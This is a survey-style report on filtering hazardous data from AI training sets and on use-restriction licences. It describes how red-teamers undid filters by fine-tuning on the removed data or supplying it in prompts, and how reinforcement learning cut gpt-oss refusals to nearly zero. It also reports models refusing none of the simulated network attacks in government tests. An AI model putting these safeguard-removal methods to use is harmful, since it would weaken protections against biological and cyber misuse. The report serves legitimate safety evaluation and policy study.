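At the largest model size, DETER raised the attacker's work to 20 times that for filtering alone, and its lead grew with every increase in size. But the attacker still needed only 2.09 million tokens, equivalent to a few hundred scientific papers or 0.010% of the model's training data. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these budgets are small and that every method failed within them. With document filtering, undoing the filter took slightly fewer tokens for the largest model than for the smallest, even though the largest had about nine times as much training text.

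These figures seem to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtered models were still behind after 300 million tokens, some 3,000 times as many. Most of the gap is probably because the two studies measured different things, though the models also differed in size and subject. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, which takes little text, whereas the WMDP exam tests knowledge of particular facts. A publisher who reports a filter's resistance in tokens should therefore name the test used to measure it.

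Glarou and Jaggi trained only one model for each setting, and the largest had a billion parameters, so it is too early to say whether DETER's lead would continue to grow. Classifier errors also do more harm than in plain filtering, because the developer trains the model against any harmless document that ends up in the suppression set.

### Whether a model can work out what is missing

Critics object that even with better filters, a sufficiently capable model might reconstruct dangerous knowledge, because that knowledge follows in part from ordinary science. The model could do so during training, by combining hints from many documents, or later, by reasoning from general chemistry and biology when a user asks.

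*Connecting the Dots* (2024) supports the first possibility. It trained language models on scattered evidence for a fact that no training document stated. A model trained only on the results of individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased, and one trained only on input-output pairs could define the function that linked them. The models did this without examples in the prompt or written-out reasoning. The hidden facts were simple, though, while a working laboratory method contains many details that people found by trial and error and that do not follow from a general principle.

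Rathi and Radford found that filtering reduces the target skill proportionally more in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in models of up to three billion parameters trained on protein sequences instead of text. These results seem at first to answer the objection that larger models fill in the gaps left by filtering, since the effect should then have shrunk with scale.

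But these models are small by current standards, and the tests mostly measured how well they predict text or sequences. None of the tests let a model reason at length, run searches or check its conclusions, which is how the leading models now solve hard problems. The results are good evidence that filtering limits recall, but a multiple-choice exam given to a seven-billion-parameter model cannot settle how much of the missing knowledge a far more capable model could derive.

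### Proxy tests and lost science

Another limit of the exam is that WMDP-Bio tests facts related to biological threats, while an actual attack would also take planning, equipment and practical skill. A model that fails the exam could still help someone find papers, plan experiments or diagnose mistakes, and one that passes could add little to what a search engine provides. O'Brien and colleagues treat their use of proxy knowledge as the main limit on their results, along with their use of a single model size and a single subject. But because the proxy knowledge is harmless, they could publish their models and most of their methods for others to attack.

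Their measures of harmless knowledge also omit the fields where a filter aimed at biological threats would do the most damage to legitimate work. They tested the models on high-school and college biology but left out MMLU's questions on virology and medical genetics, because these overlap with the proxy exam. A filtered model that answers school biology as well as before may be much less useful to somebody developing a vaccine.

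Glarou and Jaggi's results give some idea of how the damage spreads. The table shows how much each method raised their largest model's error on the correct answers to exam questions, compared with no filtering.

| Method | Medicine (target) | Biology | Other subjects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

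Every method reduced knowledge of biology as well as medicine, but barely affected other subjects. The loss in biology was about a third of the loss in medicine for both kinds of filtering, and about a seventh for DETER.

Anthropic did not pursue filtering as its main protection against chemical and biological weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards there, said that removing only the most specific information had little effect on the models' abilities, and that removing enough to reduce them would probably have taken out so much biology and chemistry that the models became far less useful to scientists. O'Brien answered that Wei had given no figures, and that nobody outside the company could tell how carefully it had designed the filter or whether it had replaced the lost text with harmless biology. He added that Anthropic can do without filtering because it monitors how people use its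 models, which a publisher of open weights cannot do.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, written with the research company AE Studio, describes a way to avoid the trade-off. It calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because a developer who wants one version of a model with virology and one without has to train both. Its method, GRAM, gives the model a separate group of added neurons for each sensitive field. When the training data includes a virology text, GRAM freezes the general weights and updates only the virology group. The developer can later keep or delete each group, so one training run with four fields produced 16 possible versions.

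In tests on models of up to five billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering out the text and was similarly resistant to fine-tuning. A publisher could presumably release the weights without the sensitive groups and give the complete model to vetted laboratories. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its products, and it concedes that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for either GRAM or filtering to separate them.

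### O'Brien's change of mind

The filtered models' scores rose during fine-tuning, and the study showed that the models could use information from a prompt. The study's first announcement overstated these results, quoting Casper as saying that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts" (University of Oxford, 2025).

By autumn 2026, Kyle O'Brien, who had led the filtering work, regretted presenting the study too optimistically, as a demonstration of what filtering can do, when he should have stressed how an attacker would get around it. Filtering does stop a model from learning things, he wrote, but it is not enough for open-weight models, because an attacker can fine-tune the model on the missing material or put that material in the prompt.

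His reasons had more to do with how people now use models than with new data. In 2025 he had played down the problem of prompts and search tools because he assumed that a person who already had the relevant papers would gain little from a chatbot that could read them. A year later he was running AI agents around the clock on his own experiments and found them a great help, even though he knew how to do the work himself. An attacker with the right papers might benefit in the same way. He now thinks a robust safeguard would have to stop an open-weight model from learning dangerous material, even when someone tries to teach it, or from reasoning about that material in a prompt. He believes that nobody yet knows how to build such a safeguard and that extending existing methods will not be enough.

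Some replies questioned whether any company treats filtering as a complete solution. One argued that companies that advertise their filtering tend to release only weaker models openly, so it matters little whether the filtering works. O'Brien disagreed, citing Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very capable model whose Chinese developer, Moonshot, had publicised its filtering. Another reader had become more hopeful about filtering over the same period.

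O'Brien's measurements remain valid and are compatible with his new position. Filtering protects against people who have neither the missing material nor the means to retrain a model, and it survives the casual fine-tuning that removes other safeguards. Tse and colleagues value filtering for its durability but also advise developers not to rely on it alone.

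## Hazardous-data filtering in released models

A developer that filters a commercial model's training data rarely trains an unfiltered copy for comparison, since the second copy could cost as much as the first. Outsiders therefore seldom learn what the filter achieved. OpenAI has published a partial comparison for biology, and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, has published one for hacking. The fullest comparison covers much smaller models, which work with protein sequences instead of text.

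### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on August 5, 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company trained them on trillions of tokens of text after removing harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material from GPT-4o, a hosted model. The card's description of the training data covers this filter in one sentence, without figures. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets to about half their size.

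Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They wanted to test whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss past the "High" threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it can give novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, suitable data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero without lowering its performance on a difficult science exam. They then trained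 one version on biology tasks with a web browser, and another on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the solver must break into a program to find a hidden string.

The biology version improved substantially but stayed below the threshold. It beat o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below High, by one point on one of four in-house tests and scored lower on the other three. It also did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

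The hacking version scored slightly higher than the original on professional-level puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error. Neither version could complete an attack on a simulated network. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set.

OpenAI concluded that even a well-funded attacker could not bring gpt-oss to the High level, and that the release would add little to what other open models could already do. Two of those models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the tests. On most biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. OpenAI had not fine-tuned the other models, so the comparison probably overstates the lead of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues warn, though, that a series of releases could make open models dangerous even if each is only slightly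 more capable than the last. They advise developers to consider a model's absolute danger as well as how much it adds to the danger from existing models.

OpenAI showed its methods to three outside reviewers: SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked most urgent.

### What the test leaves open about the filter

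The study gives little evidence that filtering helped keep gpt-oss below the threshold. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model that performs about as well on general science and mathematics. OpenAI had not halved the biology data for o4-mini. If halving had an effect, gpt-oss should have done worse than o4-mini on biology once neither model refused, but it did about as well as its general ability would predict.

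Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". They also suggest, more hopefully, that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. Neither conclusion is secure. The two models differ in more than their biology data, and halving a dataset is much milder than removing it, since a fact that appears in a hundred papers would still appear in about fifty. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the CBRN filter, which targets more specific material than the biology datasets cover.

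More seriously, Wallace and colleagues never trained the model on the documents the filter had removed, a limitation they acknowledge and say might have kept the scores lower. Such training is the attack that weakened the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, and the one a test of a data filter most needs to include. The study is therefore poor evidence about the filter, though it is good evidence about how dangerous gpt-oss as a whole was in August 2025.

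### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that is good at hacking, on October 23, 2026, and published the weights in November. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives the fullest account of Moonshot's filtering. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, though nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced this to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between the main training run and the final one, and to security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. For the open release, Moonshot removed security data from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

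AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot did not aim to make the model harmless. It argued that open models also help defenders, for instance by letting more organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review.

The company measured the result on its own unpublished test, built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing, which is usually the most serious thing an intruder can achieve. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports four scores:

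| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, built without the data removal | 90.5% |

Few developers publish a comparison of results with and without the filter. Here, removing the data appears to have had a small effect. The new training raised the score by 57.2 points without the filter and 47.7 points with it, so the filter reduced the gain by about a sixth. The released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

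Even that small effect is uncertain. All four percentages fit a test with just 21 tasks, of which the models would have solved 7, 17, 18 and 19. If the test was that short, the filter cost the model two tasks, which could easily be chance. The test may also understate the effect, because the unfiltered build was already near the maximum score and because three attempts can hide a difference in reliability. If all tasks were equally hard and each attempt independent, a single attempt would succeed with probability *p* where

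1 − (1 − *p*)³ = 0.905 or 0.810.

That gives about 54% for the unfiltered build and 43% for the released model, a slightly wider gap than the published scores show.

The filter achieved Moonshot's stated aim. The unfiltered build would have outscored DeepSeek's model, and the released one scored just below it. Moonshot also says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But because the aim is defined by what others have released, it permits more hacking ability each time a competitor publishes a stronger model. This is how the gradual escalation that Wallace and colleagues warn of would happen.

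The comparison also cannot show what filtering from the start would do. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", so the filter applied only to further training of the finished K3, whose weights already contained whatever it had learned about security. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, were never trained on the removed text. A version of Kimi trained from scratch without security material might have scored far lower than 81%, or it might have learned most of the same skill from ordinary code.

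Moonshot's scores are for the released model, before any fine-tuning. Training it on security exercises could presumably recover much of the lost 9.5 points, but there is little reason to do so because the released model already solves four out of five tasks.

### What government testers found

On December 8, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own results in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*. Mythos 5 is an Anthropic model from June 2026. Anthropic restricts who can use it and monitors requests to block dangerous ones. AISI used three new cyber ranges (simulated company networks with deliberate weaknesses) with stronger defences than its earlier ones.

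Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of that network, K3.1 Pro succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close without finishing. Neither model broke into the most difficult range. The results show that the two models are roughly equal, but there were too few attempts to tell which is better. Each successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42 to run.

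K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to modify or jailbreak it. For attacks like these, the data removal was in practice the only safeguard inside the model, and the model could still take over a simulated network unaided. However, the ranges had no staff watching for intruders, and AISI cautions that success there does not mean a model could break into a well-defended network.

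The contrast with the previous version is large. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 just before Moonshot published its weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it well behind the leading American models:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
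|---|---:|---:|
| Flaws in Chrome's V8 engine for which the model achieved code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |
| Completed network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

K3 was nevertheless the strongest open-weight model on these tests at the time, ahead of Z.AI's GLM-5.2. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks either.

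The July tests also help to interpret Moonshot's own numbers. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the V8 test, and 33.3% on Moonshot's test, but the similarity is a coincidence because ExploitBench gives credit for intermediate steps such as crashing the program. K3 never managed to run its own code on ExploitBench. Moonshot's test requires running code, and K3 succeeded a third of the time, so Moonshot's tasks must be easier or the hints must help a great deal. An 81% score on them would not by itself have shown how dangerous the new model was, and the network tests give better evidence.

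The December tests used new networks, so the July and December counts can't be compared directly. However, K3 was far behind the leading models of its day, whereas K3.1 Pro, despite the filter, matched a leading model released four months before K3.1 Pro was announced. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones on hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. K3.1 Pro's lag was at the short end of that range, so the filter did not noticeably lengthen the usual delay. An unfiltered release might have trailed by less, but AISI did not test that build.

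Two hosted OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had already broken into the range that K3.1 Pro failed to breach, which supports Moonshot's claim to have stayed behind the frontier. Hackers can still expect an open model with that level of ability before long. Martin cites an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that today's best closed models will probably have open-weight equivalents in 2027.

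### Virus data in biological models

Some models learn from biological sequences instead of text. A protein language model, for example, is trained on strings of amino acids, and scientists use it to predict how a mutation will change a protein or which parts of the protein touch when it folds. Developers usually publish the weights of such models. These models are small, cheap to run and useful for medicine, but they might also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

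Refusal training makes little sense for sequence models that don't hold conversations, so developers rely on filtering the training data. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. Its developers found that this made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins.

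To test how long such protection lasts, Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes that its developers had excluded from its training data, and some of its potentially dangerous abilities improved. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* points out that nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so the fine-tuning results can't show how much of the lost ability came back.

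That study, from October 2026, fills the gap by training both kinds of model. Its researchers, several of them at AISI, used the design of an existing protein model, ESM-2, to train new models from scratch at five sizes between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Each model was trained on about 315 billion tokens. At each size, one version had all the data, and the others had progressively narrower sets of proteins removed, from all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms to only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

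The filtered models did worse on viral proteins in tests of filling in hidden amino acids, predicting the effects of mutations and predicting which parts of a protein touch. Their performance on other proteins barely changed.

The effect of filtering grew with model size. Predictions about mutations were scored by rank correlation, where 1 means that the model puts mutations in exactly the same order as laboratory experiments do. Between the smallest and largest unfiltered models, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196. Among models trained without viral proteins, it rose by only 0.071, or 36% as much. For non-viral proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

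The average loss does not reflect large differences between virus families, however. In the largest model, retroviruses, the family on which the unfiltered models had been best, accounted for about three-quarters of the loss in filling in viral sequences. They were also the only family with enough evidence to conclude that predictions about mutations got worse. A developer who reported only the average would overstate the protection against most other viruses.

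Further training on the removed proteins restored the lost performance with little computation. The table gives the computation needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size at predicting hidden amino acids. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

| Parameters | Computing to recover (exaFLOPs) |
|---|---:|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 |
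| 3 billion | 14–24 |

For the largest model this takes between 12 and 20 hours on one high-end processor, at a cost of $47 to $79. By the usual rule of thumb, which is six operations per parameter per token, the original training took

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (315 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ operations,

or 5,700 exaFLOPs. Undoing the filter therefore costs at most 0.4% of what it cost to build the model. The price is similar for text models, since the study estimates that one retraining attack on a *Deep Ignorance* model would cost about $50.

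Recovery took more computing in larger models, and only part of the increase comes from the extra arithmetic they do for each token. The largest model has 20 times as many parameters as the 150-million one but needed between 32 and 83 times the computing, so it must also have needed more data. This contradicts Rathi and Radford's finding for text, where larger models recovered after training on a smaller share of their original budget. The protein study trained every model on the same amount of data, while in practice larger models usually get more, which may explain some of the disagreement. The cost of recovery rose to $79 at three billion parameters, which would not stop anyone who has the data and knows how to train a model.

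The retrained models lost a little ability on non-viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, this loss was larger than any the filter had caused, but far smaller than the gain on viral proteins. The loss would matter little to an attacker interested in viruses.

### Facts and skills

O'Brien and colleagues suggested that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. If so, it should also work better on narrow facts than on a skill such as hacking, which consists of abilities that every good programmer has. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how the program uses memory, run tools, diagnose failed attempts and try again. Fixing ordinary bugs takes the same abilities. A developer who removed every document about security would therefore keep most of the data that teaches these abilities, and removing that data too would leave a model that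 cannot program.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best evidence for this argument. It scored 47.7 points higher than K3 on Moonshot's test after training from which the company had removed security data. Some of the gain may come from material the filter missed, since security content is scattered through general programming data and Moonshot has not said how much its filter caught. But that material is unlikely to account for most of the gain.

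The gpt-oss study supports the same conclusion. Wallace and colleagues found that the model's hacking failures usually came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Extra training on hacking puzzles helped little. If general weaknesses limit a model's hacking ability, that ability should improve as developers make the model a better agent for ordinary work, regardless of how they handle security data.

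Kimi K3 is a partial counterexample. In July 2026 it was strong at programming but could not complete a single exploit on the V8 test, so programming skill does not automatically bring hacking skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible reason. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. If those outputs covered general knowledge and programming but little security, K3 would have lacked the relevant training. This is speculation based on an allegation, but if it is right, the choice of training data limited K3's hacking ability for a time.

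The released models offer less evidence than one might expect that filtering removes factual knowledge. Halving the biology data had no visible effect on gpt-oss. The protein models give better evidence because they allow a comparison within a single study. In the two largest sizes, filtering damaged predictions of a viral protein's fitness (how well it does its job for the virus) more than predictions of its stability (how well it keeps its shape). This is probably because all proteins obey the same physics when they fold, so a model can learn about stability from non-viral proteins, while fitness depends more on the particular virus. The effect of filtering, then, depends on how much a model can still learn about the subject from the remaining data, and it can learn a great deal about hacking from text on ordinary programming.

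Missing facts are also easy to put back, as the prompts in *Deep Ignorance* showed. Most of the improvement in the biology version of gpt-oss came from ending refusals and from the web browser. The browser was almost useless for hacking, where the model did not try to use it in 74% of attempts and made progress from the results in only 4%. A search engine can supply a missing fact in seconds, but not the practice that makes a good hacker. A filter on facts therefore removes more from the model but protects less once the model has internet access.

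None of these cases fairly compares the two kinds of filtering. Moonshot filtered only the later training of a very large model, OpenAI halved some datasets and published no unfiltered version, and the protein models do not work with text. A proper test would involve training one language model from scratch without biological-threat material and another without security material, then comparing each with an unfiltered model of the same size. The models would have to be large enough to be capable of hacking when unfiltered, and few organisations besides the leading developers could afford to train them.

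## What use-restriction licences say and how widely they are used

A use-restriction licence costs the developer far less than retraining and can prohibit harmful uses, such as harassment, that no filter could remove from a general-purpose model.

The RAIL (Responsible AI Licenses) Initiative has promoted these licences since 2019. The webinar summary in the Open Source Initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?* traces the idea to worries about careless AI releases and to events such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data. The first licences covered source code and finished applications, according to the RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL*.

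### From software to model weights

In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), Contractor, McDuff and colleagues argued for extending use-restriction licences to AI models. Companies had published many ethical guidelines, but nobody could enforce them, and legislation was slow. Some developers held their work back, as OpenAI did when it first released only a small version of GPT-2. A licence would let developers share a model and still have a legal claim against people who misused it.

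Contractor and colleagues showed how to turn a model's documented weaknesses into licence terms. Their example is an image-captioning model that worked badly in low light and always gave an object a name, even if the object was absent from its training data. Their sample clause forbids using the model to describe surroundings to visually impaired people, because a wrong caption could endanger them. Such a clause also denies the tool to people who might accept the risk.

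An older software licence includes the condition "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Almost anyone can believe they comply with that, so later licences list particular uses.

BigScience (2022) wrote the first OpenRAIL licence for a machine-learning model, its own BLOOM, and other projects adapted the text:

| Licence | Written for | Forbidden uses | Main changes |
|---|---|---:|---|
| BigScience RAIL 1.0 (May 2022) | BLOOM | 13 | – |
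| BigScience OpenRAIL-M (August 2022) | Any model | 13 | Covers images and other content as well as text |
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | Stable Diffusion | 11 | Drops the bans on impersonation and on unlabelled machine-made content |
| BigCode OpenRAIL-M | StarCoder | 14 | Adds a ban on malware and drops the duty to update |

Surprisingly, Stable Diffusion's licence omits the clause that BigScience had just expanded to mention deepfakes, even though an image generator is much better suited than a language model to faking a picture of a real person. The remaining clauses forbid defamation and harassment, so they cover many malicious deepfakes but not every deceptive one.

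A licence counts as a RAIL if it restricts uses and requires anyone who passes the material on to keep the restrictions. "Open" at the start of the name means that the material is free of charge and that recipients may modify it and share it under their own terms, as long as these include the restrictions. "Research" means that only research is allowed. The letters at the end show what the restrictions apply to: D for data, A for an application, M for a model and S for source code. OpenRAIL-M, for example, is an open licence that restricts the uses of a model, and the code published with the model may have an ordinary open-source licence.

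### BLOOM's licence clause by clause

BLOOM's licence gives every user a free, worldwide, irrevocable right to copy, modify and distribute the model, along with any patent rights needed to do so. The licence also covers modified versions of the weights and any new model trained on BLOOM's outputs to behave like BLOOM. Otherwise, a company could avoid the restrictions by training a new model to copy BLOOM's behaviour. The licence does not cover the training data.

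An attachment lists the 13 forbidden uses. They include breaking any law, exploiting minors, spreading falsehoods or personal information to hurt people, harassment, impersonation, and publishing machine-written text without saying so. The list also forbids fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights, several kinds of discrimination, medical advice, and uses in policing, courts or immigration. It does not name weapons or malware. The ban on illegal uses covers most private attempts to make either, but a government's lawful weapons programme would not break it.

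Some of the bans depend on the user's intent and others on the effect of the use. BLOOM's licence forbids any use that "has the effect of" discriminating against a protected group, so an employer who used the model to rank applicants could break this rule unknowingly. BigCode's licence forbids only uses intended to discriminate, which makes it easier to obey but makes a breach harder to prove.

The flow-down clause applies to anyone who distributes the model or a derivative, which includes running it as an online service. The distributor must put the restrictions into its own agreement with users "as an enforceable provision" and give recipients a copy of the licence. It may otherwise choose its own terms and charge for the product. BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1* gives the example of a company that fine-tunes a BigCode model and sells it as a coding assistant. The company's terms of service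 must contain the restrictions, so they also bind its customers.

Mitchell (2023), a practising lawyer, pointed out in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* that this clause obliges the distributor to make the restrictions enforceable but does not clearly oblige it to enforce them. The clause also leaves open whether the distributor, the original developer or the person harmed could sue. StarCoder's licence is looser still because it also accepts similar restrictions.

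BLOOM's licence reserves BigScience's right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if someone breaks the terms. This right has no practical effect on a downloaded model. BigCode, whose licence has a similar clause, explains that its models contain no mechanism for remote restriction. It says a licensor can cut off only people who use the model through a service, by revoking their access keys.

Users of BLOOM must also make "reasonable efforts" to use the latest version. According to the RAIL Initiative, BigScience intended this for emergencies, such as the discovery of a dangerous fault. But users feared they would have to pay for every upgrade, even to a worse model, and later licences such as StarCoder's dropped the duty, which was the only term that resembled a recall.

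The licences are weakest on termination. BLOOM's licence has no general clause ending a user's rights after a breach. Users automatically lose rights only if they sue over patents, and then they lose only the patent licence. BigCode's version is firmer because it leaves out the word "irrevocable" and makes obeying the restrictions a condition of the grant. In US law, this difference can decide whether a user who breaks a restriction infringes copyright or merely breaches a contract. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which apply to older Gemma models, go further by letting Google end the agreement after any breach and requiring the user to then delete every copy.

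### The policies of Llama and Gemma

Meta's Llama licences and Google's Gemma terms put most of their restrictions in separate acceptable use policies. Each agreement incorporates its policy by reference, which gives the policy the same force as the rest of the agreement. Google reserves the right to change its policy, whereas the list of restrictions in BLOOM's licence is fixed. This lets Google respond to new kinds of misuse, but a company that builds a product on an older Gemma model can't be sure which uses the policy will allow next year.

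Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* is more specific about physical danger than BLOOM's list. It forbids military uses, weapons development, illegal drugs, malware and the operation of critical infrastructure. It also forbids users to "circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", which seems to cover the many modified models that no longer refuse requests. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has a similar rule but, unlike Meta's policy, bans sexually explicit content in general, with exceptions for science, education, documentaries and art.

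These documents often forbid the same thing in different words. Suppose a comedian uses a model to write a speech in the style of a living politician and publishes it with the label "parody, written by AI", without asking the politician's permission. The table applies only the impersonation clauses to this example.

| Licence or policy | What it forbids | The labelled parody |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | "To impersonate or attempt to impersonate others" | Unclear |
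| BigScience OpenRAIL-M | The same, if "without their consent" | Unclear |
| StarCoder | Impersonating people "for purposes of deception" | Allowed |
| Llama 4 | Impersonating someone "without consent, authorization, or legal right" | Probably allowed |
| Gemma (2024) | Impersonation "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive" | Allowed |

The answer for the first two depends on what "impersonate" means. The word can describe both a stage impressionist and a fraudster, though only the fraudster expects to be believed. Meta's clause is less strict than it sounds because it belongs to a section on intentionally deceiving others, and the label makes deception unlikely.

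Licences also differ on medical advice. BLOOM's licence forbids using the model to provide it or to interpret test results, so a doctor who has the model draft an explanation of a blood test breaks the licence even if she corrects every line. StarCoder's licence forbids this only where the output is meant to replace professional advice. Meta and Google forbid practising a profession without a licence, a restriction that does not apply to a licensed doctor.

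Researchers complained about such overreach early on. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion on Hugging Face, one user objected to the duty to label machine-written text. The user worked on linguistic steganography, which hides secret messages in ordinary-looking prose, and a label would draw attention to that prose.

### How many models carry restrictions

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) provided the first large counts. It found that about 40,000 repositories (pages from which people download a model or software) had adopted RAIL licences by the end of 2023. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. The last count in the table is calculated from its percentage.

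| Date | Repositories with a RAIL licence | Share of those with any licence |
|---|---:|---:|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% |
| May 2025 | about 79,000 | 12.1% |

The number of models with use restrictions nearly doubled after January 2024, but their share fell by half. The share probably fell slightly more than this, because the 2025 study counts every licence with use restrictions as a RAIL, while the earlier one listed 3,566 Llama 2 repositories separately. Open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which permit any use, covered 61.5% of licensed models in 2025. More than a million models had no stated licence.

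These counts do not separate developers who chose use restrictions from those who had to keep them. In January 2024 text-to-image generators were the most common type of model under such a licence, and McDuff and colleagues attribute this to Stable Diffusion. Anyone who fine-tuned Stable Diffusion and shared the result had to keep the restrictions, so a single popular release could lead to thousands of restricted repositories. By downloads, RAIL licences ranked fourth, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

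Better evidence of what developers want comes from a website where they could assemble their own licence. Between March 2024 and May 2025 they created 308 licences, and about half of them customised the restrictions. Research-only licences were the most popular type. Ten clauses were compulsory, so only the use of the other fifteen shows what developers preferred. McDuff and colleagues report that clauses against deception, lawbreaking and malware were the most common, while those about activities that risk death or injury were the least common. They suspect that developers found it hard to imagine a text generator killing anyone. Developers who filter training data for biological threats clearly do consider such harm possible, but they make far more capable models than most people who used the website.

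The drafters agree on a core of restrictions. In 2024, McDuff and colleagues sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into only 22 distinct restrictions. Nearly every licence covered discrimination, disinformation and illegal uses. The licences differed most on health and military uses. One developer interviewed for the study said that licensing was "not our expertise". McDuff and colleagues recommend standard clauses that developers can choose from, much as Creative Commons offers for creative works.

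### The return to permissive licences

Several major developers have since dropped their restrictions. DeepSeek released its V3 model with use restrictions, then published its reasoning model, R1, under the MIT licence. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced on April 2 that the new generation of Gemma would use Apache 2.0. The older terms and their prohibited use policy still apply to earlier versions. Other model families, including Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral's models and IBM's Granite, already had open-source licences without use restrictions.

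The same has happened with data. The Allen Institute for AI first released its Dolma corpus under a licence with use restrictions, then switched to one that requires only attribution. This allowed it to release OLMo, the model it trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0. Restrictions on a dataset can complicate the licensing of everything built from it.

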